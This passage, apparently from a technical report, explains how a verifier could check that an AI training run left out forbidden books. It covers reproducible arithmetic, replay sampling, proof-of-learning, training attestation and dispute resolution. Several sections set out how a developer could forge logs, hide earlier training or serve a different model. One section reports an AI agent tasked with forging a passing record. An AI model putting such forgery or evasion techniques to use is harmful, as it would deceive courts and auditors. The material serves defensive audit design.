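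The only extra information that Hawkeye, built by Badash and colleagues, needs from the developer is the type of GPU. The team fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix circuits to work out how the circuits add and round. Given 16 products, for example, the circuit in the A100's generation of chips adds eight to the running total and then the other eight, while the one in the H100's generation adds all 16 at once. The team then wrote software that imitates each circuit on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' exactly on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices they tried.

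The imitation is very slow. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple laptop-class processor. One step of the hypothetical run needs about $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and would take that processor about 70 years. Many processors could share the work, but Hawkeye is better suited to settling a dispute about one small calculation than to repeating a run. It also covers only matrix multiplication on certain NVIDIA chips, and Badash and colleagues have not yet built it into a complete model.

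A verifier would also need to know how the software library combines the small blocks into a large product. Yang and colleagues reconstructed this for NVIDIA's closed library. On three recent GPU types, their replacement matched the library's output bit for bit, except where a bug they found in the library affected the result.

The remaining approach is to write every operation so that it gives the same bits everywhere. Cooper and colleagues did this for a model's linear layers, which account for most of its computation. Their kernels fix the order of addition according to the shape of the matrices, and gave identical results on all three GPUs they tested. Repeating a complete training run exactly also requires making every other operation, the data handling and the communication between machines reproducible.

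### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that it had trained in this way. Gensyn sells verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn describe the model as the first fully auditable open-source language model.

The team trained the model on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs in six machines. The run took 80,957 steps and 27.8 days of active training. It used RepOps, an operations library that always adds numbers in the same order and never uses fused multiply-add. RepOps also treats numbers extremely close to zero as zero, because Apple's GPUs do so and the other chips can be made to match. To divide by a whole number, NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, which can give a slightly different answer from true division, so the team used reciprocals everywhere.

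The data stream doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. A seed and a list of the source files determine a single sequence of text windows, $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$, each 4,097 tokens long. With $R$ GPUs numbered from 0, GPU $r$ processes window $W_m$ when $m \bmod R = r$. Adding GPUs changes which GPU processes each window, but each step still uses the same windows.

The program hashed the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state at every step. Engineering problems interrupted the run, so the team completed it in seven segments, restarting each time from an earlier checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and the team compared the two sets of hashes to confirm that the restarts had worked.

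To check a step, an auditor loads the recorded state on one ordinary computer with an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or just a standard processor. The program does the work of the 48 GPUs one after another, adds up their gradients in the same order as the cluster did, updates the weights and compares the hash. Gensyn's speed measurements imply that a typical step would take about 15 minutes on a single H100, and longer on a cheaper device. The whole run would take about 2.4 years on that H100, so the team proposes that many auditors check different steps. Gensyn published checkpoints only every 100 steps, so checking a step between two checkpoints presumably means first replaying every step since the earlier one.

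The price of exact repetition was high. The team compared its system with an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model on the same six machines:

| Training method | Tokens per second | Times slower than ordinary PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bf16 | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| Reproducible, bf16, no hashing | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| Reproducible, int8, no hashing | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| Reproducible, int8, hash at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 |

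Int8 is an 8-bit whole-number format that speeds up multiplication. Open-1B used it for most of its matrix multiplications, so the 5.2 figure understates the slowdown from reproducibility alone, which is closer to the 8.8 for bf16. The cluster's slow network also slowed ordinary PyTorch, which narrowed the gap. On a single machine, without the network, the int8 version was 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch even without hashing.

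Some of this extra time is avoidable. Hashing took about six seconds per step because the program first copied the data from the GPUs to the main processor. The team expects to remove nearly all of that delay by hashing on the GPUs instead.

The final loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, also differed from the ordinary bf16 run's by about 0.2 nats (natural-log units). This means the typical probability assigned to the correct token differed by a factor of about 1.2. The int8 format probably caused this gap, because adding in a fixed order doesn't by itself make the sums less accurate. A developer could avoid the gap by using reproducible bf16, but that would slow training more.

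Open-1B shows that exact replay across different hardware is possible for a complete pretraining run. The hypothetical run would need about 1,600 times as much computation. If it normally took three months, a 6.7-fold slowdown would stretch it to 20 months. The RepOps library is also proprietary. A court's expert would want to inspect it or test it against independent software before relying on it, because a flaw could let a false record pass.

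### What an ordinary run allows

Suppose the hypothetical developer has already trained its replacement model with ordinary software, on a cluster that the verifier can't recreate. Comparing hashes of the weights is then useless. The verifier can still load a recorded checkpoint, recompute the next stretch of training on the listed data, and measure how far the result $w'$ is from the developer's next checkpoint $w$. It accepts the stretch if

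$\lVert w' - w \rVert \le \tau$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. It has to be larger than the reproduction error, the small difference between an honest checkpoint and its honest recomputation, or honest developers will fail. Since differences grow from step to step, short stretches permit a tighter tolerance than long ones.

Any tolerance for rounding differences also allows other small changes. In the old run, the forbidden books supplied on average only 24,000 of the 15 million tokens in a batch, so secretly putting them back would alter each step slightly. The verifier would have to measure whether such a change is larger than the reproduction error for that model and hardware.

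## How can a verifier check a training run without repeating all of it?

A verifier who replays one stretch of training learns only about that stretch. To check a whole run using a fraction of the original compute, the verifier has to choose stretches that would expose a dishonest developer, and the developer must have saved enough information to restart the run at each of them. The training transcript holds this information: the data in the order the run used it, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.

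### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trainers keep a record of each training run, originally to deal with thieves who copy a model and claim to have trained it. Only the real trainer has the history of the model's weights. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and logs the settings, the items of data in each batch and a signature of those items. A trainer with confidential data can publish only the signatures and reveal the items when a verifier asks for them.

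The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints. In each epoch (a full pass through the data), the verifier reruns the stretches of training where the weights moved furthest and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints, allowing for hardware differences. Honest training tends to move the weights a little at a time, so large movements are a good place to look for a faked history.

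If the run started from another model's weights, that model needs its own proof, and so does each earlier model, back to one that started from random weights. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. It would help with the upstream claim, because a developer that continued from a checkpoint trained on the forbidden books would have to produce the old model's transcript, which would include those books.

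The 2021 scheme was designed to catch a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. The hypothetical developer has already paid for its run and might be willing to pay again to hide the books. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. The check should catch any cheating that takes a feasible amount of computing power. The paper also had to deal with several attacks that other researchers had found on the 2021 scheme.

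### Comparing a replay with the record

For replays, Choi and colleagues use a test from the earlier work. Let $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ be the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of a stretch, and let $\hat{W}_i$ be the verifier's result after replaying it. The normalised reproduction error is

$e_i = \dfrac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$

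The error is the distance between the two end points divided by the average distance the weights travelled. If the weights moved 10 units both times and finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 per cent. The stretch of training passes if the error stays below a threshold $\epsilon$ in nearly all replays.

### A seed that depends on the data

Replay can't rule out a run that started in a suspicious place. The developer could declare that its "random" initial weights were the old model's weights, and every later step would replay correctly. A statistical test of whether the weights look random helps, but a cheat can get around it. Choi and colleagues instead take the choice away from the developer by computing the random seed from the dataset:

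$s = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, h_N \,\|\, q)$

Here $h_1$ to $h_N$ are the hashes of the $N$ items in the dataset, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins strings end to end. The developer picks $q$, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public random-number generators then turn $s$ into the initial weights and the order of the data. The verifier can recompute $s$ from the manifest's hashes alone and check that the first checkpoint is the one it dictates. (The generators have to give the same numbers on both sides' machines, which ordinary GPU generators don't always do.)

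Suppose the developer trains on a dataset that includes a pirated novel and later presents a list without it. The seed depends on the dataset, so the shortened list would produce different initial weights and a different data order, and the saved checkpoints would match neither. The developer also can't design batches that push the weights towards the old model, because it must fix all the data to get the seed, before it knows what the weights will be at each batch.

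Choi and colleagues support this with only an informal argument. The seed also doesn't stop a developer from computing it from the clean list and then secretly mixing the novel into the batches. To detect that, the verifier has to examine the training itself.

A developer that receives new data during the run can compute a new seed for each addition before training on it. This would work under an order that allows dated amendments to the manifest.

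### The memorisation test

Replaying a stretch costs as much as training it did, so Choi and colleagues looked for something cheap enough to run on every stretch. They found that a model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and that the advantage then fades. They measured how far a checkpoint $W$ has memorised an item $d$ as

$M(d, W) = \bar{L}(W) - L(d, W)$

where $L(d, W)$ is the model's loss on the item and $\bar{L}(W)$ is its average loss on held-out text, which the run never used. The seed also decides which text the developer holds out.

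In an honest transcript, memorisation of an item jumps at the first checkpoint after the run used it. The verifier samples 1 per cent of the data from each stretch of training and checks whether the jump appears at that checkpoint. If the sampled items had no connection with that stretch, about half would show a jump above the median for the whole dataset. If 80 out of 100 do, chance is not a believable explanation. A checkpoint that the developer made up will not show this pattern.

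The new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original run. They require four sets of loss calculations, each covering text equal to 1 per cent of the training data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text. If the run is divided into 18 equal stretches, replaying one of them adds another 5.6 per cent.

The main experiments trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text in 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. To imitate a dishonest developer, the researchers added undeclared data to a single stretch of training, either 50 per cent extra from the same source or 5 per cent extra made up of code from GitHub. The memorisation test found nothing, because a verifier can't test for items it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved noticeably further in the altered stretch,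 and replaying it produced weights well away from those in the recorded checkpoint. In a smaller, 70-million-parameter model, replay exposed an addition of about 3 per cent.

Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions of data and "cannot yet detect copyright violations". Even the 3 per cent addition was about 20 times the forbidden books' share of the hypothetical developer's original data. They also warn that an attacker could add a modest amount of data to just a few stretches of training, which random replays would probably miss.

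Unlike the verifier in these experiments, a verifier in the book case knows what to look for. With a sealed copy of the books, the verifier could measure how well each checkpoint predicts them and look for sudden improvements. The GPT-2 experiments don't show how well this would work for a book that makes up a tiny part of the data in a stretch of training, and lawful quotations from the books could also cause small improvements.

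### How many steps to replay

The arithmetic is simplest if replay is exact, so that any hidden data in a replayed step produces a wrong hash. The fully reproducible model Open-1B is a convenient example, because its run took 80,957 steps. If $k$ of the $n$ steps in a run used hidden data and the verifier replays $m$ steps at random, the chance of missing all $k$ is approximately

$P_{\text{miss}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k$

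To have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one, the verifier needs the following number of replays:

| Steps that used hidden data | Random steps to replay | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 810 (1 per cent) | 300 | 0.4 per cent |
| 100 | 2,400 | 3 per cent |
| 10 | 21,000 | 26 per cent |
| 1 | 76,900 | 95 per cent |

If hidden data affected 1 per cent of the steps, replaying about 300 steps would be enough in a run of almost any length. If it affected only ten steps, the verifier would have to replay about a quarter of the run, whatever its length.

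Each Open-1B batch held about 4.9 million tokens, so a novel of 120,000 tokens fits easily into one training step. In the hypothetical developer's run of a million steps, a verifier would have to replay 950,000 random steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that one. All 200,000 books would fill 1,600 batches even if the developer packed them as tightly as possible, and about 1,900 random replays would probably include one of those batches. Random replay can therefore show that the developer didn't put the whole collection back, but using it to prove that a single book is absent takes almost as much computation as repeating the run.

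Those figures also assume that the verifier can start from any step. If the developer saved checkpoints only every 100 steps, the verifier has to replay whole 100-step stretches, and a developer who expects this can put its hidden data in consecutive steps. Open-1B's run would have 810 such stretches, and 810 consecutive steps would fit into nine or ten of them. With nine, the verifier would need to replay about 230 stretches, or 28 per cent of the run, to have the same 95 per cent chance that 300 separate steps would give.

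On ordinary hardware, the verifier compares weights within a tolerance, so it may pass a step that contained hidden text. If the comparison catches only half of such steps, the verifier needs about 600 replays instead of 300. If only one step was altered, even replaying the entire run once would have only a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

### Checking steps during the run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that avoids the gaps between checkpoints by checking steps during training. A program runs alongside the training software and records every step. Before each step, it records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state. Afterwards, it records the new fingerprints. It signs each record together with a hash of the previous one, then replaces the signing key, so nobody can rewrite an earlier part of the chain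 without detection.

The program then computes a random-looking number from the records so far and a secret of its own, and replays the step if the number falls in the lowest 1 per cent of the range. The developer has already committed to the result by then, so it can't cheat only in the steps that will escape a check. The replay runs moments later on the developer's own machines, so nobody has to find matching GPUs years afterwards.

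Hashing every weight at every step would be slow. The system instead multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed random matrix $Q$ with fewer columns, and hashes the smaller result:

$r = \theta Q, \qquad Q^{\top} Q = I$

Liu and Sharma call this a sketch. If $Q$ has $l$ columns, the sketch contains $l$ numbers for each row of weights. To alter a row without changing those numbers, someone has to alter at least $l + 1$ weights in it. A developer that swaps in different weights between steps therefore either changes the sketch or has to change many weights, which makes the program's spot checks of individual weights more likely to find a changed one.

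The record includes a hash of every sequence of tokens of a certain length in the training data. A verifier can hash a passage from a forbidden book and search the record for that hash, although changing a single word in the passage would prevent a match.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When 1 per cent of steps were replayed, it detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time in the quantities that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. With the system running, training a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The hypothetical model is 35 times larger and would need thousands of GPUs, so the overhead could be quite different.

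A replay rate of 1 per cent still offers little protection against one hidden book. According to the paper's analysis, a step in which hidden data altered both the weights and the optimizer state has at most a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. For $k$ such steps, the limit is $0.99^k$. If the developer packed all the forbidden books into 1,600 steps, the limit would be about one in ten million, but a single novel in a single step could escape 99 times out of 100. The general guarantee is weaker still, because it also has to cover tampering that changes a few weights but leaves the optimizer state alone.

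### What Training Witnesses takes for granted

The system depends on the attestor, a program that produces the signatures and the secret random numbers. It runs on the developer's machines, and its code is obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that the developer can't understand or alter it. Liu and Sharma describe this as an engineering assumption. They had an AI agent, Kimi K3, try to produce a false record that would pass as valid, and it failed after eight hours. A company defending a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars could put far more effort into forging a record. Their formal analysis assumes a cryptographic proof instead of the obfuscated program, but that would be slower.

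The system does not guarantee anything about the initial weights, because its designers wanted it to work for fine-tuning existing models. A developer could therefore start from the old tainted model and still produce a perfect record of the training that followed. To check a clean retraining, the verifier should combine the record with a seed that is derived from the dataset and fixes the initial weights.

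The developer also gets only one attempt at each run. If the developer aborts it, the verifier rejects the record, because a developer hiding forbidden data could otherwise retry until the random checks missed it. Large training runs crash for innocent reasons, so a court would need a rule for restarts, such as continuing the same chain of records from the last signed step.

Finally, the system can answer exclusion queries, or queries about whether a run left out a particular sample, only if the verifier has access to the training data as well as the model. Liu and Sharma call this the open training setting. The hypothetical developer would therefore have to open its dataset to the verifier, presumably under a confidentiality order.

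### Settling a disagreement over a replay

If a verifier's replay doesn't match the record, the developer may blame the verifier's equipment. A method from Gensyn, the company that later trained Open-1B, can settle the dispute with very little computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) considers a case where two parties have run the same training program and got different results, and a referee lacks the computing resources to run it.

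In a run of 80,957 steps, each party could send the referee hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, which narrows the dispute to about 810 steps. Both parties rerun those steps with 100 more closely spaced checkpoints, which narrows it to about eight, and a third round identifies a single step. The reruns add less than 1.1 per cent to each party's original computation.

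The parties then break the disputed step into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and list the hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry that differs. If the parties agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes that one operation to see who is right. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If one party fed in different text, the referee can compare it with the agreed training data.

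The method guarantees the right outcome if at least one party is honest, which is a reasonable assumption when the parties are opponents in a lawsuit. It also requires runs to be reproducible bit for bit, since otherwise two honest parties would disagree almost immediately. The 2025 version achieved this only for programs on a single GPU using 32-bit numbers, and Open-1B later extended it to a cluster.

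Arun and colleagues' method reduces the referee's work, but each party still has to run the whole program first, which an author suing the hypothetical developer could hardly afford. It would be more practical to apply the method to one stretch of training that the verifier has already replayed. The court's expert would then examine one multiplication instead of two competing accounts of a week's training.

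### What counts as a match after a full rerun

If a court orders a complete repeat on ordinary hardware, the weights will never match, so the verifier has to decide whether the new model is similar enough to the developer's. Computer makers face a comparable problem in MLPerf, the MLCommons consortium's set of tests for how quickly different machines can train the same model to a required quality.

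One of these tests trains Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from random weights until its score on held-out text reaches 3.3. According to MLCommons, entrants may adjust only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up. Their runs must also match the reference convergence points, which record how much training the reference runs needed to reach the target. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* describes a program that checks each entry for deviations from these points. It lists a minimum of three runs for a large language model and 40 for one medical imaging test.

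The reference runs themselves vary a good deal. *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, a report by psyhtest on the project's GitHub page, reproduces the figures for one batch size. Twenty runs needed between 196,608 and 233,472 samples of text to reach the target, with an average of 215,040 and a standard deviation of about 12,000, or 5.6 per cent of the average. psyhtest complained that other runs were reaching the target sooner than expected from the reference runs. An honest run can therefore fall outside the expected range because the range is wrong.

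MLPerf repeats each test, drops the best and worst results and averages the rest to reduce ordinary variation. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining variation at very roughly 5 per cent for most tests.

A court's verifier could borrow the method by training several models with different seeds on the committed dataset and checking whether the developer's training curve falls within their spread. This would probably expose a developer that started from an old checkpoint, because its model would reach the target much too soon. It would probably not reveal the forbidden books, because they made up only 0.16 per cent of the original data and their effect would be too small to distinguish from a variation of 5 per cent.

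It would be more informative to compare how well the models predict the forbidden books themselves. If the developer's model is clean, it is effectively one more run from the same group. With $n$ reruns, the chance that an honest developer's model happens to predict the books better than all of them is

$\frac{1}{n+1}$

If a verifier compared the original run with three reruns, an honest developer's run would look the most suspicious of the four a quarter of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes 19 reruns, each as large as the original. The verifier could use fewer by assuming that the results follow a bell curve, but three or four runs are not enough to test that assumption.

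### Reinforcement learning

These methods work best when the training data exists before the run begins. In reinforcement learning, where the model is trained using scores on its own answers, only the prompts exist in advance. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their protocol because a developer can't derive a seed from data that the model hasn't generated yet.

The developer can hash each batch of answers as the model produces it, which lets a verifier replay the weight update later. But the replay would succeed even if the old tainted model had written the answers. To rule that out, the verifier has to load the recorded checkpoint and generate the answers again, which works only if generation is as reproducible as the weight updates.

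A less demanding check is to calculate how probable the logged answers are under the recorded checkpoint. Answers from a very different model would often look improbable, but the old model and its replacement share most of their training data and may give similar answers.

The scores are also hard to check. They may come from a reward model, which the verifier would need to obtain and trace back to the data it was trained on. They may also depend on outside tools, such as a website that has changed since the model consulted it during the run. When a tool's original response is no longer available, the verifier has to rely on the developer's log for that part of the check.

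## How easily can training records be falsified?

The easiest way to falsify a training record is to edit it afterwards. An employee of the hypothetical developer could delete the pirate site from the list of sources in a few minutes. If the court already holds a hash of the original list, the edited list won't match it. Without an earlier hash, the verifier has to look for inconsistencies. Removing the forbidden books leaves the list 1,600 batches short, so the editor has to fill the gap with something else. The verifier can also load a checkpoint, measure how well it predicts the next batch in the log, and compare the result with the logged loss. That would catch a crude substitution, but changing 0.16 per cent of a batch hardly affects its average loss.

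A developer that plans ahead leaves the books off the list from the start and trains on them anyway. The hash matches because the list was already false when the developer filed it. This takes no extra computation, but somebody has to copy the books to the cluster and write the code that mixes them in, so storage logs and sworn testimony may reveal the scheme.

The main technical check is replay. *OVIG* (2026) describes a recent version and tests it on models including the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. In each test, the researchers falsified 200 randomly chosen stretches of training out of 1,000. In one kind of attack on the language models, they changed a single token of the declared input. The check caught every such attack and rejected no honest stretches.

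That change is far smaller than the 3 per cent addition that replay detected in the earlier experiments by Choi and colleagues. But the test covered only changes that show up in the gradient, and a careful cheat would choose replacement text that hides the change. *SciCheck* (2026) compares a run with snapshots from a reference run. It resembles the book case less, because its models had at most about 500,000 parameters and its mildest data attack corrupted a tenth of the training examples.

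### Hiding an earlier phase of training

A developer that secretly continues training the old model has to pass off the old weights, or something close to them, as a random starting point.

A statistical test of whether the weights look random checks their values as a group and ignores each value's position in the model. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that weights can pass such a test even when someone has arranged them to suit the final model.

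A seed computed from the dataset prevents this because it determines every starting weight. The developer could still record the correct starting weights and then falsify the first stretch of training so that it appears to end at the old model. The weights would have to change much more in that stretch than in ordinary training. The verifier should therefore always replay the opening stretches, as well as any chosen at random.

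### Serving a different model

A developer could also carry out a clean run, document it honestly and keep serving the old model. The training record would pass every check because it is true. The developer would have to pay for a complete training run and not use the result, so this makes sense only if the clean model is noticeably worse than the old one.

To detect the switch, the verifier has to examine the servers. It can hash the weights file there, preferably without warning, and compare the hash with the examined model's. If the developer compresses models before deployment, the verifier can apply the same compression to the examined file and hash the result. The developer could also train the clean model further on the forbidden books after the inspection, so each update needs its own record and comparison.

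The verifier can also send the same prompts to the public service and to its own copy of the examined model. The most useful prompts are the openings of passages that the old model could recite and the new one can't. The requests should come from ordinary customer accounts, because a developer that recognised them could direct them to the new model. If the service sent 1 per cent of requests to the old model, 300 test requests would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once.

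The verifier should keep these questions secret. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows how a model's owner can exploit advance knowledge of an audit. The researchers constructed training data that made decision trees, a simple kind of model, accurate on the auditor's data and inaccurate on real data. The attack worked on all six benchmark datasets they tried. A language model is much more complicated, but a developer that knew which passages the verifier would test could train the served model not to recite them.

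### Presenting other data as the source of the same weights

Forging means claiming that a model was trained on a different dataset from the one actually used. The developer keeps the weights and checkpoints unchanged but replaces the forbidden books in the log with lawful text that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.

This is conceivable because a training step uses only the average of the gradients in a batch. In a model with a single weight, two examples with gradients of 3 and 5 average 4, and so do two with gradients of 2 and 6, so either pair would produce the same next weight. For the hypothetical model, the replacement has to match 70 billion such averages at once.

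Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, proved that such replacements exist under certain conditions. Let $g$ be the average update from a batch of $b$ random examples, $\mu$ the average over all possible examples, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single example's update. Then the probability that a batch's update lies at least $\varepsilon$ from the overall average is limited by

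$P(\lVert g - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon) \le \dfrac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$

As batches get larger, their updates cluster more tightly around the same average. If two batches' updates are each within $\varepsilon$ of that average, they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, even if the batches have no examples in common. A verifier who tolerates that difference can't tell from the log which batch the developer used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a training log cannot by itself prove that a model never learned from a particular item.

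The theorem has four premises:

- The verifier accepts some error, however small.
- The developer can choose the batch size.
- The developer can draw unlimited new examples from the same source as the original data.
- The developer can enlarge the original dataset before forging it.

The last premise limits the result. Thudi and colleagues prove that almost any dataset is part of some larger dataset that someone can forge, but they don't prove that the developer's actual dataset is forgeable. They also note that their proof does not show what the replacement data would look like.

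The required batches can also be impractically large. If $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the bound falls to 1 per cent only when a batch contains $10^{14}$ examples, which is more than the number of tokens in the hypothetical training set. A developer that searches for a good match may succeed with far fewer examples, so experiments are needed to determine whether forging is practical.

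Thudi and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They drew many random batches that excluded a chosen image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about $10^{-6}$, not counting any hardware noise. Larger batches reduced the error considerably, which would help a forger because commercial language models train on very large batches.

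### Using a forged log to deny that an item was in the data

A membership inference test estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) examined whether a model's owner could counter a correct test result with a forged training log. For example, a novelist might present a test result suggesting that their novel was in the data, and the developer would reply with a log showing how the same model could have been produced without it.

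Kong and colleagues reported valid forgeries for at least 98.8 per cent of the images in MNIST and 87.8 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These figures are little help in judging whether a careful replay would expose the forgeries, because the researchers required the forged model to be close to the original and to get the same results from membership tests, but did not require the difference to be as small as the rounding error in an honest rerun.

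The method also fails for unusual items, because no combination of the other data has the same effect on the model. Kong and colleagues proved this for a simple linear model trained on one item per batch, where the unusual item differs from all the others in a certain direction. Their experiments used only images. In text, a software licence with thousands of near-copies would probably be easy to replace, while a novel with an unusual style or invented vocabulary would be harder.

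### Exact replay leaves no room for rounding excuses

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reject the premise that the verifier must accept some error. They describe conditions that a verifier can check at a recorded checkpoint. If these are satisfied, no other batch from the available data gives exactly the same update. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including ones that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training and produce clearly different final models. In a talk, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes about copyrighted training data.

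This argument is strongest when the verifier replays a deterministic run on the original hardware and software, because any difference then points to a false record or a broken check. In other cases, the verifier has to know how much a replay can differ from an honest record.

### How large honest and forged errors are

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured both kinds of error. They trained four models: a network with 1,601 parameters on census data, one with about 62,000 on MNIST, a transformer with about 658,000 on film reviews, and one with 5.7 million on CIFAR-10. They reloaded each checkpoint, repeated the next training step ten times and recorded the largest distance from the original result. Then they replaced the training data with the published forging methods and measured the distance again.

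| Number format | Largest honest error | Error after replacing a whole batch | Error after replacing one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | About $10^{-6}$ | At least 10,000 times the honest error | About 10 to nearly 100,000 times the honest error |
| fp16 | About $7 \times 10^{-5}$ | At least 10,000 times | Varied widely |
| bf16 | About $6 \times 10^{-4}$ | About 100 times | As low as the honest error in some cases |

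A verifier who has measured the honest error would easily detect the replacement of a whole batch. Suliman and colleagues therefore conclude that the existing attacks are not stealthy, but their figures support this less well when only one example is replaced. In bf16, with batches of 100 examples, the forged error from such a replacement was sometimes no larger than the honest error and sometimes about ten times larger. A verifier would have no reason to reject a step whose error is within the honest range.

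The disputed material in the book case would also be a small part of each batch. Suppose the developer cuts its text into sequences of 4,096 tokens. A batch then contains about 3,660 sequences, and a single novel fills about 30. If the run shuffles its data well, almost all of the novel's sequences will land in different batches. To remove the novel from the log, the developer would have to forge about 30 steps, replacing one sequence in each. Large runs commonly use bf16, so both the number format and the novel's small share of each batch would make forgery easier.

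Other findings favour the verifier. The quality of the forgeries varied with the example and the stage of training, and a developer would need a good forgery at every step that used the novel. Suliman and colleagues found that an example was easiest to replace when the model already predicted it well, because it then contributed little to the gradient. An image classifier that sees the same pictures many times learns to predict most of them well, but a language model that reads a page of an obscure novel once probably won't predict that page well.

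Every model in the study had fewer than six million parameters, while the hypothetical model has 70 billion. Finding text that matches so many averages may be much harder, but honest errors might also grow with the model. Suliman and colleagues found no connection between model size and honest error, but they tested only a narrow range of sizes. Nobody can safely use these results to predict either the difficulty of finding matching text or the size of honest errors for a model more than 10,000 times larger.

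The right tolerance also depends on the hardware. When Suliman and colleagues used deterministic settings, the MNIST network's honest error was zero on the same GPU type, but about $10^{-6}$ between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. With ordinary settings, it was about $10^{-8}$ on the same type and $10^{-7}$ between types. A verifier who measured $10^{-8}$ on its own GPU and set that as the limit would wrongly reject an honest developer who had used the other type. Raising the limit would let the honest developer pass, but would also make forgery easier. The verifier should measure honest errors on the hardware the developer used, or at least on the same pair of GPU types.

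### How rare a convincing replacement is

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated what share of all possible data could replace a given item within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Under fairly general assumptions, that share shrinks at least as fast as

$\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$

where $d$ is the number of values in a data item and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. If $d - r$ is 98, making the tolerance ten times stricter reduces the limit by a factor of $10^{49}$. The same pattern holds for batches. A forger that draws data at random from a realistic source is therefore very unlikely to find a replacement once the tolerance is strict.

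Dixit and colleagues accept that a forger can construct suitable data deliberately rather than choose it at random, but they argue that such data would look unusual enough for statistical tests to detect. Their analysis treats data as continuous values, whereas text consists of separate tokens, so the formula doesn't give a probability for a page of a novel.

Suliman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about exact forgeries. In certain simple networks, infinitely many batches can give the same gradient if the inputs can be any numbers. But pixels take whole values from 0 to 255, and the researchers know of no efficient way to find a matching batch that obeys this rule. They conjecture that finding one may not be feasible. If the data is text, a verifier can also read the replacement and see whether it is nonsense.

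### Identical text from another source

Some forged logs reproduce the training run without error. If the developer trained on a pirated copy of a novel and later bought the same edition, it can list the purchased copy in the log. Because the text is identical, every gradient is too, and even an exact replay on the original machine will succeed. Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a castle with identical Lego blocks borrowed from two friends. When one friend asks for a block back, the builder can return the other friend's unused block and leave the castle as it is.

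This matters only if the court's order covers files from a particular source rather than the work itself. The verifier then needs receipts, delivery dates and the publisher's confirmation, because no calculation on the weights can show where a file came from.

Near-copies of deleted data also give developers a way to falsify records. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes drawing training batches with publicly verifiable randomness, so that a developer can't hand-pick convenient ones. The paper notes that this doesn't help if the dataset already contains items with almost the same effect as the deleted one, so it adds a test that flags such items as suspicious. For books, most such items would be near-duplicates that a text search should find anyway.

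### Preparing the false record before the commitment

A forger needs to know the real updates before choosing replacements. If the court already holds the list of data and its order, the forger can no longer change them. But the developer could train in secret, work out a false record, then file a commitment and pretend to begin training. Thudi and colleagues also note that a rule against changing logs is not enough, because an owner can create a new log.

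Computing the seed from the dataset makes this much harder, because an altered list would produce a different seed, which would not match the checkpoints from the secret run. A court could strengthen the rule by adding its own random number to the seed after the developer files its list, so that no record from an earlier secret run would have the right starting point.

The developer could still add a forbidden novel to some batches of the official run. But the seed would already have determined which lawful text the log must show for those batches, so the developer couldn't search for text that imitates the novel's effect on the model.

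### What forging would cost

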